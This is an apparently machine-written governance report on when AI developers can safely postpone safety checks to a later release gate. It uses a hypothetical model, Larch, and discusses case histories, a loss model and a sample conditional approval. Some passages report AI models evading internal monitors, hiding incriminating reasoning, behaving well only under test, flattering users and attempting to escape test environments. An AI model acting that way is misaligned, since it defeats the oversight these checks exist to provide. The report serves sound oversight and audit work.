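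Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, argued that Google appeared to have broken promises to publish safety information, which it made at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, added that without a card nobody outside Google could tell whether it had tested the model at all. *We’re in Deep Research* pointed out that OpenAI had likewise published neither a system card for deep research nor an explanation for its absence, although the company did give Transformer some information when asked.

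Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, suggested that the first Gemini card lacked detail either because Google had not finished testing or because it had finished and was holding back the results. Kahn and Nolan report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025) that a Google spokesperson called any suggestion that the company had broken its commitments "inaccurate".

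In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of a breach of trust. They asked the company to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to name its outside testers (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by the UK institute.

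On the available evidence, Google was late with both a document and a test. If its account is right, it ran internal tests before the release, and the public learned of the results weeks afterwards. But Google told TIME that it gave the model to the UK institute only after 25 March, too late for that test to influence the first release. OpenAI's document was late, but its extra tests came before the wider release they were meant to inform. The card's publication date does not show whether the tests were on time. An auditor can check that by comparing the dates in the test records with the date the first outsider got access.

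It may be reasonable to delay a full report, because an experimental model may change within weeks. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promised a detailed technical report only once the whole model family was generally available. But delaying the full report does not justify releasing a model to hundreds of millions of people without a short statement of the tests done and the main results.

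Labels other than "experimental" can also remove a requirement. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model". A model can also keep its label permanently. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page has no entry for Gemini 2.0 Pro because, according to a footnote, Google released it only as an experimental model. If the framework for Larch exempts experimental releases, the exemption should end on a fixed date or at a fixed number of users, whichever comes first.

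#### Practice since then

The largest developers now tend to publish the document with the model. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and Fortune (2025) reports that the model card had leaked early that morning. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) came out with the model or later that month. OpenAI published Astra's system card and a summary, *Safety overview* (2026), at launch on 3 September 2026.

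Google also began restricting access in earnest with Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September 2026 but gave first to vetted cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program. It planned to use their feedback to strengthen the safeguards, according to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*. When Google widened access on 13 October, it explained its precautions in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi notes that the model card is 14 pages long and the safety report 217. He welcomes the length but complains that he often could not tell what the scores meant.

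Two weeks is a short time to collect feedback, strengthen safeguards and test the result. It could be enough for a narrow question, but an auditor would want to see what changed between 30 September and 13 October. The dates on Google DeepMind's page won't help much, because the page gives only one date per card, and that may be the date of an update. Its entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro is dated 27 June 2025, more than two months after the model's first card appeared.

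### Conditions for using a release as a test

Suppose Larch's developer wants to wait until limited release to check whether the filter for hacking requests blocks too much legitimate security work. The developer should first write down a question that it can answer with data from the limited release, such as whether the filter blocks more than 1 in 50 legitimate requests. It should also state which results would lead it to widen access, which would lead it to rework the filter, and when the trial will end. Otherwise it can continue the trial until the results look good, or declare success whenever the sales team is ready.

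The number of users a trial needs depends on what it is meant to measure. If forty security teams each send 250 legitimate requests a day, the developer gets 10,000 requests a day, and a filter that just met the limit would block about 200 of them. That is enough to estimate the rate, so opening Larch to the public would increase exposure but add little information. Studying very rare accidents would take more users or more time.

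The developer also has to know who these users are. Google vets organisations for Fairwind, limits access to approved teams and forbids them to resell or share it, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. A paid subscription is a weaker control. OpenAI presumably had payment details for the first deep research users, but anyone could get access by paying $200.

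Choosing the users also gives the developer some control over the findings. Testers may keep quiet about embarrassing results if they fear losing early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board decide who gets early access, which would reduce that fear and might bring in testers the developer would not have picked. For a small trial, it would be simpler to let testers report directly to the auditor and to record the reason whenever the developer removes a tester.

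The developer has to monitor the trial and review the records while they still exist. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and similar models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests, and then deletes it in almost all cases. Deletion protects customers' privacy, but it also limits how long a review can wait. If Larch's developer had the same rule and postponed its review for six weeks, the first 12 days of records would be gone. Anthropic found its April test incidents by searching logs in July, which would have been impossible with a 30-day limit.

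Monitoring may also miss what the model itself does. OpenAI's safety overview reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade internal monitors when testers tell it to. OpenAI saw this mainly in adversarial tests, and found Astra better behaved overall. Even so, a trial in which monitoring finds no problems is weaker evidence of safety for Astra than it would have been for GPT-5.6 Sol.

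Finally, the developer must be able to withdraw access quickly, as Anthropic did in June when it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the government's order. Anthropic apologised to customers for the disruption. The trial agreement for Larch should warn the forty teams that access may end without notice, so that none of them builds an essential service on it. The developer should also name the person who can end access and have that person rehearse doing so.

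### Why published weights fail these conditions

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, run them privately and pass them on. The developer can't limit the number of users, identify them, monitor what they do or withdraw the model. It can still set out a safety question before release and learn something from public reports afterward, but a bad answer can only affect its decisions about the next model. When OpenAI warned in August 2019 that misuse of the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 might change its release plans, it could change them only for the 1.5-billion-parameter version, because people who had downloaded the smaller one could keep it.

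A trial through a hosted service also doesn't test some of the risks of releasing the weights. Fable's filters are separate systems that Anthropic runs around the model, so someone with a copy of the weights could run the model without them. Users could also fine-tune the model, as Middlebury did with GPT-2, and remove its tendency to refuse. Before publishing Larch's weights, the developer would have to test the model without its filters and after hostile fine-tuning. It can run both tests without releasing anything, so it has no reason to put them off until a limited release.

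Publishing a model lets researchers study it, people adapt it to neglected languages, and defenders use it to build better detectors. One research team argued in 2019 that the benefit to defenders favoured releasing models that could write fake news. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this benefit but answered that release also enables misuse and that detectors can be evaded. Whichever side is right about a particular model, its developer needs to settle the question before publishing it.

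The developer could first offer Larch as a hosted service, then publish the weights after finishing the deferred checks. This works only if the weights stay secure until the checks are finished. In 2022 Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in these two stages, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Any check that Stability AI had postponed to the second stage would have come too late.

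## Whether a later gate can still stop a release

A developer can run a postponed check on time and on the right checkpoint and still get no protection from it, because nobody is willing to stop the release once the developer has spent the money, announced a date and promised the product to customers. A late reviewer can also only accept or reject a design that an earlier reviewer could have changed. These two problems are the strongest objection to deferral because they apply even when the interim exposure is small.

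### Why refusing gets more expensive

Even a perfectly rational company would find it harder to refuse a release late in development, so the sunk-cost fallacy that people often blame (continuing with something because of what has already been spent on it) can't be the only cause. Suppose Larch costs $400 million to train and should earn $600 million after release, and the safety team puts the expected harm from release at $300 million.

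| Gate | Earnings to come | Costs still to pay | Expected harm | Net result of going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | $600 million | $400 million | $300 million | −$100 million |
| Before release | $600 million | None | $300 million | +$300 million |

On these figures, the company should not train Larch but should release it once it is trained, even though the company's estimate of the danger is the same at both gates. A fixed limit, such as refusing any release with an expected harm above $200 million, would help because it would lead to the same decision at both gates. Telling the reviewer to ignore the money already spent would not help, because the second row already excludes it.

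### A reactor near Detroit

The clearest precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). In January 1956, the company applied to the Atomic Energy Commission to build and run a fast breeder reactor, a fairly new type that produces more nuclear fuel than it uses. The site was on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. The commission's safety advisers were "at best noncommittal" about the design, but in August the commission issued a provisional construction permit without a public hearing.

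The permit allowed the company to build the reactor but not to run it. Before running it, the company would have to submit a final hazards report showing that the finished design was safe. The regulation behind the permit included most of what a careful deferral needs. An applicant had to state which information was missing, why, and roughly when it would arrive. The commission could then issue a permit if it had enough information for reasonable assurance that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could run at that site without undue risk.

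Three unions argued that the commission had to be as sure of the reactor's safety before construction as before operation. A divided appeals court agreed in 1960, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision a year later.

Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, held that Congress had set up a step-by-step process in which a construction permit did not guarantee an operating licence. The commission had good reason to make only a tentative finding at first, because reactor technology was changing quickly and the builders might solve some problems during construction. The commission had used the same procedure for all nine of its provisional permits for developmental power reactors, and the congressional committee that oversaw it had never suggested a change.

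The unions did not trust the commission to disregard the company's enormous investment when deciding whether to grant an operating licence. The majority pointed out that even the company and the government accepted that the commission had no authority to consider the investment. The company had known from the start that it might lose all of it. To get an operating licence, it would need a public report from the safety advisers and a definitive safety finding, after hearings at which the unions could object, and the unions could then go to court. Even with a licence, the company would have to raise the reactor's power in steps, with a public hearing at each one. The Court would not assume in advance that all these safeguards would fail.

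Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, dissented. He read the law as requiring the safety finding before construction, and he doubted that a later one would be impartial. Once millions had gone into the plant, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". He saw a pressure besides money, writing that "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'" An official who refuses at the end also implies that someone was wrong to let the work begin, and at an AI company that may have been the same official.

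Congress had heard both sides of this argument in 1954. Industry witnesses complained that a company could spend heavily on a reactor and then be unable to run it. Senator Humphrey feared that the spending would push the commission into granting a licence. He withdrew his amendment after being given assurances, but the justices disagreed about what those assurances meant. Douglas thought they required a full safety finding before construction, while the majority thought they concerned only hearings and other procedures.

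The majority mostly addressed what the commission was allowed to do, while Douglas predicted how its officials would behave. Both could be right, because a rule can forbid officials to consider an investment, but nobody can easily check whether the investment influenced them. The commission did at least have to apply a standard, "adequate protection" of the public, that stays the same as a plant nears completion.

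This was also an easier case for deferral than most in AI. A reactor without fuel cannot release radiation, so the radiation risk during construction was close to zero, and the main danger was that the later gate would no longer be able to stop the project. A half-trained Larch, by contrast, can already be stolen. The commission also did not own the reactor, whereas an AI company usually reviews its own product.

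### The fuel melt of 1966

The company got its licence, and the Enrico Fermi plant, which Time priced at $85 million, began operating in 1963. *Meltdown Proof* (Lochbaum, 2013) describes what went wrong. Towards the end of construction, the builders had added zirconium plates below the reactor core as an extra safety measure. If all cooling failed and the core melted, the plates were meant to spread out the molten fuel so it could cool. Touran (2022) dates the addition to 1959, three years after the original permit.

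Two of the plates broke loose, and one of them blocked about 97 per cent of the coolant to two fuel assemblies. In June 1966, workers noticed that the coolant leaving some assemblies was 20 to 25 per cent hotter than expected, and by August it was 40 to 47 per cent hotter. They shut down the reactor, rearranged assemblies to even out the temperatures, and started it again. On 5 October, while operators were slowly raising the power, the two assemblies partly melted. Tashimo (1970) reports that the operators saw several abnormal readings and shut the reactor down in an orderly manner. The reactor restarted several years later.

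The accident does not settle whether Douglas or the majority was right. A definitive safety finding in 1956 could not have covered the plates, because the builders had not yet added them. The plates were there when the commission licensed the reactor, but its final review did not prevent the failure. Neither Lochbaum nor Touran links the accident to pressure from the investment.

The accident is better evidence about raising power in steps, which protects people only if an unexplained reading stops the next step. The workers had two such readings that summer. OpenAI made a similar mistake when it restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July 2026 without understanding what its models had been doing. If Larch's developer plans to widen access in stages, it should require someone to explain any serious anomaly before the next stage begins.

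### Problems that a late reviewer cannot fix

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, flatter users and encourage their anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. Some expert testers felt that the finished model was slightly off, but results from formal tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good.

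By that point, OpenAI was choosing between launching the update and withholding it. It launched the update and later described this as "the wrong call". A reviewer involved earlier could have asked for the changes to be tested together, or for the thumbs-up data to be given less weight.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, make a broader version of this criticism. They compare safety cases for AI with those for aircraft, nuclear plants and other dangerous systems, and find that the AI versions mostly justify the decision to deploy. In these, a developer tests a finished model, finds no serious problem and concludes that the model is safe. Aerospace engineers also test their engines, for example against bird strikes, but they argue mainly that their design decisions reduced the chance of failure.

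Safety engineers try first to eliminate a hazard and then to reduce whatever risk remains, but by the time of release it is often too late to eliminate the hazard.

| Problem found at release | What the developer could have done earlier | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows how to make a dangerous pathogen | Leave some of the relevant papers out of the training data | Add refusals and filters, which users may get around |
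| Nobody can follow the model's reasoning | Choose a design that keeps the reasoning readable | Monitor only what the model does |
| The model flatters its users | Change what training rewards | Add instructions against flattery, or return to an older version |

The usual reply is that a developer has too little evidence for an early safety case. Before training, there is no model to test, and nobody can predict a model's behaviour from its training data the way an engineer can calculate the load on a wing. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods from their field may not work well for AI. They also warn about "paper safety", meaning safety documents that only rubber-stamp a decision. An early safety case with little evidence could easily become such a document.

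Early on, a developer has no test results, which is a good reason not to claim that the finished model will be safe, but it can still record its design choices. The work could be divided as in the reactor regulation. Before training, the developer would argue that it can probably make a model of this type safe, and would say which design choices are meant to address which hazards. Before release, it would argue that the actual model is safe.

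Feakins and colleagues object to writing a separate safety case for pre-training, because decisions at different stages affect each other. The developer could avoid that problem by keeping one document and extending it at each gate. A request for deferral should list the fixes that will no longer be available at the later gate. If Larch's developer postpones its biology review until after pre-training, it still has to decide before training starts whether to exclude certain virology papers from the data.

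### GPT-4 in India

Microsoft says that it and OpenAI set up the processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review their most capable models before first release. In 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India. Roose (2024) reported in the New York Times that some OpenAI employees believed the test used the then-unreleased GPT-4. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said he had been told that Microsoft did not have the board's approval. In his account, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

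Microsoft at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, it said further research had shown that Bing ran "a small flight" (a limited trial) that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. It confirmed that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand and said approval came later.

Nobody had granted a deferral, so the test had no agreed limits and no later gate. The approval afterwards could not have worked as a gate, because a refusal would have ended the test without undoing it. Microsoft's mistaken denial suggests that its spokesman had no reliable record of which model the test had used, or did not check it. With an ancestry record, he could have found out quickly.

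The test itself probably did little harm. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that the model was not a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* also reports that the incident was one of the warning signs that led OpenAI's board to briefly dismiss Sam Altman in 2023.

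OpenAI warned Microsoft that it was moving too fast with Bing Chat, which used an unfinished version of GPT-4, according to a Neowin article citing a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. Microsoft still launched it publicly in February 2023, then limited the length of conversations after users received odd and sometimes very personal replies.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in the same lawsuit that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board's review. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she said no when asked whether she thought he had been telling the truth. This is one witness's account, in a case brought by the owner of a rival company. Larch's developer could guard against such disputes by requiring whoever grants an exemption to send it to the reviewers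 in writing.

### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI's leaders set a May 2024 launch date for GPT-4o, and testers then had to fit the evaluations under the company's new Preparedness Framework into a single week, according to a Washington Post report republished by the Sun Journal. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. One person familiar with the matter said, "We basically failed at the process."

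OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of its preparedness team said that a week was enough to complete the tests, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and the company was rethinking its approach. The team had rehearsed the tests for several weeks and booked evaluators in advance. In the published results, OpenAI rated the model low in three of four risk categories and borderline medium in the fourth, persuasion.

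In April, the preparedness team and company leaders agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The launch date was fixed, but this fallback plan let a reviewer reject the new version without cancelling the launch. The plan was less useful if the results were unclear, because the Safety Advisory Group had been warned that it would have little time to analyse them.

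Florida makes harsher claims in its 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI. Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* reports the state's allegations that the tests needed months and that OpenAI made proper testing impossible by moving the launch forward to beat Google by a day.

OpenAI said in 2024 that it would allow more time for testing in future. But in 2025 Storyboard18 relayed a report, based on eight sources, that the company had recently given its testers only a few days to check new models. The report appeared shortly before the release of OpenAI's o3 model. If the report is accurate, OpenAI broke its promise within a year.

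### Late checks that changed a release

Late checks sometimes delay or narrow a release. OpenAI held back some of GPT-4o's multimedia features at launch to continue its safety work. In April 2025 it withdrew an update that made the model flatter users. The rollout finished on a Friday, the problem was clear by Sunday, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the metrics look good.

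In April 2026, Anthropic postponed the general release of Mythos because its leaders worried about the model's hacking ability, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. In June, the White House demanded safety checks on GPT-5.6. Business Today's *OpenAI's next flagship AI model faces launch delay* (2026) reports that Altman told staff the government would approve access "customer by customer" during the preview period. OpenAI also delayed part of its work on Astra that summer, though much of the delay came during training, when changing course was easier.

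In each of these cases, the developer removed features, limited the customers, went back to an older version or waited, rather than abandoning the model. Reviewers seem more likely to act when they have options between approval and refusal, so Larch's developer should prepare some before the later gate. It could keep an older model ready to launch in Larch's place, or build a version of Larch without the riskiest tools.

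These cases cannot show how often late gates work. A company has little reason to announce that it blocked a release, and unhappy employees have more reason to talk to reporters about a gate that failed than one that worked.

### Signs that a gate has lost its power

Before relying on a later gate, an approver should ask for its record. Kokotajlo said that OpenAI's safety procedures, including the joint board, rarely seemed to slow anything down. A record with no refusals is a warning, but teams may have fixed problems before asking for approval, so the approver should also look for delays, narrowed approvals and withdrawn requests. If reviewers have approved twenty releases unchanged, the approver should expect them to approve Larch too.

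A launch date set before the test results are in is another sign that a later gate may be unable to stop a release. Companies need some dates, since they have to reserve computers and coordinate with partners. The approver should ask what would happen on that date if the test went badly. For GPT-4o, the answer was to use the older version. If the launch team for Larch has no answer, or has signed contracts with penalties for late delivery, the company has made it hard to refuse the release before anyone has seen the results.

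The reviewer should not report to the person responsible for the launch, who can influence the reviewer's pay and promotion and will probably hear about any doubts first. Moving the reviewer to another department doesn't solve this if both departments answer to an executive who has promised the launch date. Board members can have a similar conflict. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company, nine of the eleven directors of the non-profit that controls OpenAI also sit on the board of its for-profit company. Those nine have to weigh the non-profit's mission against the interests of investors. For Larch, the developer could let the reviewer speak directly to a director with no stake in the launch, and require that director's agreement before anyone overrules a refusal.

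## Deciding on a deferral and writing it down

An approver has to settle six questions before granting a deferral, including whether sign-off can be refused at the later gate. The table saves work by starting with questions that are mostly about facts, since one bad answer can rule out the deferral before anyone has to estimate a loss.

| Question | Answers that allow a deferral | Answer that forbids it outright |
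|---|---|---|
| Does a law or company policy fix the check at this gate? | No, or the policy lets a named person make exceptions | Yes, and nobody has the power to make an exception |
| Can the harm occur before the later gate? | No, or yes but only the test result is missing | Yes, and a safeguard against it is missing |
| Will the later evidence be better? | Yes, for a reason the team can name and date | None, but "no" leaves convenience as the only reason |
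| Can the company undo the step? | Yes, for example by closing accounts | No, and the check concerns a harm the step could cause |
| Can the later gate refuse? | Yes, and the team has a fallback | No |
| Is the approver independent of the schedule? | Yes | No, and nobody independent has the authority to decide |

One answer from the right-hand column is enough to refuse the deferral, however good the other answers are. For example, a team cannot make up for a missing monitor by promising an excellent test later.

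Larch's developer requires a hacking test before staff use the model. The head of safety can consider an exception if the developer's policy allows them to grant one. If the policy has no provision for exceptions, signing a form does not change it, so the team has to ask whoever can amend it, and the amendment may have to be public.

If the harm cannot occur before the later gate, the approver can skip most of the remaining work. The deferral still needs a date and someone at the later gate who can refuse approval, because the postponed check is useless if nobody acts on the result.

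Teams often say that later evidence will be better. The approver should ask what will exist at the later gate that does not exist now, such as a finished checkpoint or a working test environment, and when it will be ready, because more time does not guarantee a better test. Anthropic gave better evidence as its reason for finishing some evaluations three days late, but it admitted in the same self-review that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as giving it several attempts and keeping the best.

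The question of whether the step can be undone applies to both the access and what the model does with it. The developer can close an engineer's account in seconds, but that will not restore backups Larch has already deleted. The developer should therefore treat granting write access to backups as a step it cannot undo.

The last question is who should approve the deferral. If the head of safety's bonus depends on the launch date, someone else should decide, and if nobody else can, the check stays at its original stage.

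### Weighing an early check against a late one

Many requests will pass all six questions and still carry some risk, because the harm could happen during the wait. The small model below uses invented values to show what that risk depends on. Losses are in millions of dollars and include losses to people outside the company.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the model has a serious fault | 0.05 |
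| *e* | Loss before the later gate, if the fault is present | 10 |
| *L* | Loss after general release, if the fault is present | 100 |
| *s*₁ | Share of serious faults that the early check finds | 0.4 |
| *s*₂ | Share of serious faults that the late check finds | 0.8 |
| *k* | Chance that a failed late check stops the release | 0.9 |

If there is only an early check, it misses the fault 60 per cent of the time, and both the interim loss and the release loss then occur.

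With only a late check, the interim loss occurs whenever the fault is present. The late check prevents the release loss only if it finds the fault and someone then stops the release. The chance of both is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so 28 per cent of faulty models are still released.

With both checks, only faults that the early check missed can cause losses, and the late check may still stop the release.

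| Plan | Expected loss | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early only | *p*(1 − *s*₁)(*e* + *L*) | 0.05 × 0.6 × 110 | 3.3 |
| Late only | *p*[*e* + (1 − *k* *s*₂)*L*] | 0.05 × (10 + 28) | 1.9 |
| Both | *p*(1 − *s*₁)[*e* + (1 − *k* *s*₂)*L*] | 0.05 × 0.6 × 38 | 1.14 |

On these figures, a developer that can run only one check should run the late one. But a developer that could run both loses an average of $0.76 million (1.9 − 1.14) by dropping the early one. So when a team asks to move a test to a later gate, the approver should ask whether the team can also run a rough version now.

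The chance of a fault, *p*, multiplies all three results, so it does not affect their ranking. If a model is very unlikely to be dangerous, that is a reason to spend less on checking overall, but not a reason to check late rather than early.

#### When waiting stops being the better choice

Late-only beats early-only as long as *k* *s*₂ *L* is greater than *s*₁(*e* + *L*). The left side is what the late check saves when a fault is present, and the right side is what the early check saves. With the other values unchanged, the two plans are equal in each of these cases:

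- The chance that a failed late check stops the release falls from 0.9 to 0.55.
- The interim loss rises from $10 million to $80 million.
- The share of faults that the late check finds falls from 80 per cent to about 49 per cent.

These limits are more useful than the expected losses. An approver may not know whether *k* is 0.7 or 0.9, but can often say whether a failed test would stop a launch much more than half the time. If it wouldn't, the late check can be the worse choice even if it finds twice as many faults as the early one.

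The limits also move together. If the interim loss were $30 million, *k* would have to be at least 0.65.

#### Checks that miss the same faults

The formula for both checks assumes that their misses are independent, so the late check is as likely to catch a fault the early one missed as any other fault. That is optimistic if the same people write both checks, or if the model recognises tests and behaves well in all of them.

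Suppose the late check finds everything the early check would have found. It finds 80 per cent of all faults, including the 40 per cent that the early check finds, so it finds only two-thirds of the 60 per cent that the early check misses. The expected loss with both checks then rises from $1.14 million to $1.5 million.

Adding the early check still saves $0.4 million in this case, even though the late check would eventually find every fault that the early check finds. Half of the saving comes from preventing interim losses, and half from faults that the late check would have found without anyone stopping the release.

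If the late check found every fault that the early one missed, the loss would fall to $0.6 million. The developer should therefore choose an early check that works differently from the late one. For example, if the late check requires Larch to attack a network, the early one could examine how Larch behaved during training.

#### False alarms, costs and delay

Suppose the early check wrongly flags one sound model in ten, and resolving each false alarm costs $2 million. Since 95 per cent of models are sound, false alarms add 0.95 × 0.1 × 2 = $0.19 million to the expected cost. If the check also costs $0.3 million to run, the net benefit of adding it to the late check falls from $0.76 million to $0.27 million. If each false alarm cost more than $8 million, the early check would not be worth adding even if it cost nothing to run.

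False alarms also affect how people respond to real ones. On these figures, the early check correctly flags a faulty model in 2 per cent of all cases and wrongly flags a sound one in 9.5 per cent, so only about one alarm in six is real. Staff who learn this may start to dismiss alarms. A quick second check of flagged models would probably help more than making the early check less sensitive.

Delay can matter more than either cost. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's stricter controls significantly delayed its frontier research and added significant costs. If waiting for an early result would idle Larch's engineers for five days at $200,000 a day, the delay would cost $1 million, more than the check saves. This is the best argument for a conditional approval, which lets the engineers do some of their work within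 limits, so the developer does not have to choose between losing the week and taking the full risk.

#### Limits of the calculation

The model assumes that the developer always fixes a fault it finds early, which makes the early check look better than it is. The model also uses average losses, so it treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $1 trillion the same as a certain loss of $100 million, even though no company could make good a $1 trillion loss. The developer should set a ceiling on the worst plausible interim loss and refuse any deferral that exceeds it, whatever the average loss.

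There is no accepted standard for where that ceiling should be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists as unsolved how developers could apply criteria for acceptable risk consistently enough for outsiders to compare them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says there is no established way to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. Until there is one, the approver should write down the estimates behind each deferral so that someone can at least judge them afterwards.

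### A sample conditional approval

The closest precedent at an AI company seems to be the rule on interim measures in version 2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In it, Anthropic promises to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" without giving a date or naming any measures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic half marks on this point because the policy did not define the interim measures in advance, which left its officials a lot of discretion. The assessment called for an explicit level of risk at which development stops and a process for withdrawing a model.

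The approval below, for the pilot with twenty engineers, is meant to avoid those gaps. The engineers would start using Larch on 1 March, but the environment for the full hacking test will not be ready until 12 March. The company's policy lets the head of safety make an exception.

| Clause | Text |
|---|---|
| Model | Larch, checkpoint 40, with the hash, instructions and tools listed in the ancestry record. Any change ends this approval. |
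| Deferred check | The full hacking test, due before staff outside the test team use Larch. |
| Reason | The test environment will be ready on 12 March. Larch passed the rough test on 26 February, but we estimate that this test finds only 40 per cent of serious faults, against 80 per cent for the full test. |
| Later gate | 22 March, or the first access for an outside partner, whichever comes first. |
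| Permitted uses | Twenty named engineers may use Larch to write and review code on the isolated network. Larch may not reach the internet, production systems, backups, training code, security controls or any model's weights. Nobody may train it further. |
| Interim safeguards | The isolation and monitoring that our policy requires for a model above the hacking threshold. The security team must try to break the isolation before first use. We keep all logs for 180 days. |
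| Evidence due | The test lead delivers the full results for checkpoint 40 by 19 March, with a list of every action the monitor blocked. |
| Expiry | All twenty accounts close at 17:00 on 22 March unless the head of safety has signed a new decision. Silence counts as refusal. |
| Automatic stop | All accounts close if the monitor is down for five minutes, if Larch contacts any address outside the isolated network, if nobody records a decision on an alert within 30 minutes, or if the evidence is late. |
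| If Larch fails | The accounts stay closed, and partners receive the previous model. |
| Signatories | The head of safety approves. The head of security confirms that the safeguards work. The owner of the unit of review accepts the outstanding check. None of them has pay that depends on the launch. Any objection goes in an annex. |
| Second deferral | Only the board's safety committee may defer this test again. A new checkpoint or a new name does not reset the count. |

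The team has already run a rough test, so this follows the "both" plan. Most of the remaining clauses reduce *e* or increase *k*. In the worked example, cutting the interim loss from $10 million to $2 million lowers the expected loss with both checks from $1.14 million to $0.9 million. Making certain that a failed late check stops the release lowers it by the same amount. The line about giving partners the previous model could save as much as the more visible limits on use.

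The interim safeguards assume that Larch would fail the full test, which adds only a modest expense for twenty engineers over three weeks.

Monitors that can block an action already exist. After the July disclosures, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models for several weeks. According to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*, it restarted them with a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Larch's developer could use the same design and add the wider stop that closes every account.

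A stop this sensitive will sometimes trigger when nothing is wrong. If an engineer's time costs $150 an hour, a one-hour false stop for twenty people costs $3,000. The developer could tolerate that every day of the pilot. False stops from the same trigger on a large training run would cost far more, so the developer would need a more accurate monitor or a stop that pauses only part of the run.

The evidence is due three days before the approval expires, which gives the head of safety time to read it. If both fell on 22 March, the head of safety would have only hours to decide whether to let work continue before reading the report or leave twenty engineers idle.

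A second deferral goes to a higher body because the case for it is weaker. The team has already been wrong once about when the test would be ready, and the exposure has lasted longer than anyone agreed to. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy has a similar rule for risk reports. The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer can approve most of them, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a report if the decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

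### How an auditor would test it

The head of safety signed the approval and so should not audit it. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) takes a model common in banking and applies it to AI companies. The teams that build and sell the product form the first line and are responsible for its risks. Risk specialists, such as the head of safety, form the second line and support and challenge the first. Internal audit, the third line, is separate from both and reports to the board.

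Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that boards need internal audit because directors work part-time and depend for information on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. The chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit advises it on how far to trust that account. Schuett found no sign that any leading AI developer had an internal audit function. The EU code does not clearly require one. According to ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*, companies must make internal auditors responsible for risk only "if available".

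#### Testing each clause

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of the model, of the systems around it and of the company's decisions. Auditing decisions is the cheapest, since it relies mostly on interviews and documents. An auditor could use it to confirm that the right three people signed Larch's approval, but valid signatures wouldn't show that the monitor was switched on. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit agency that had risk registers and incident policies but failed to fix known weaknesses before its 2017 data breach.

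The auditor therefore has to check the systems as well. The table applies several of the tests that Gomez and colleagues suggest, along with some specific to this approval.

| Clause | Evidence | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Hashes of the tested file and the file staff used | Compare them |
| Permitted uses | Account list and access logs | Look for a twenty-first user or a connection to a forbidden system |
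| Interim safeguards | Monitoring records and the report on the attempted break-out | Make a harmless forbidden request and see whether the monitor blocks it |
| Evidence due | Raw test results | Check the date and checkpoint, and whether any result could have led to refusal |
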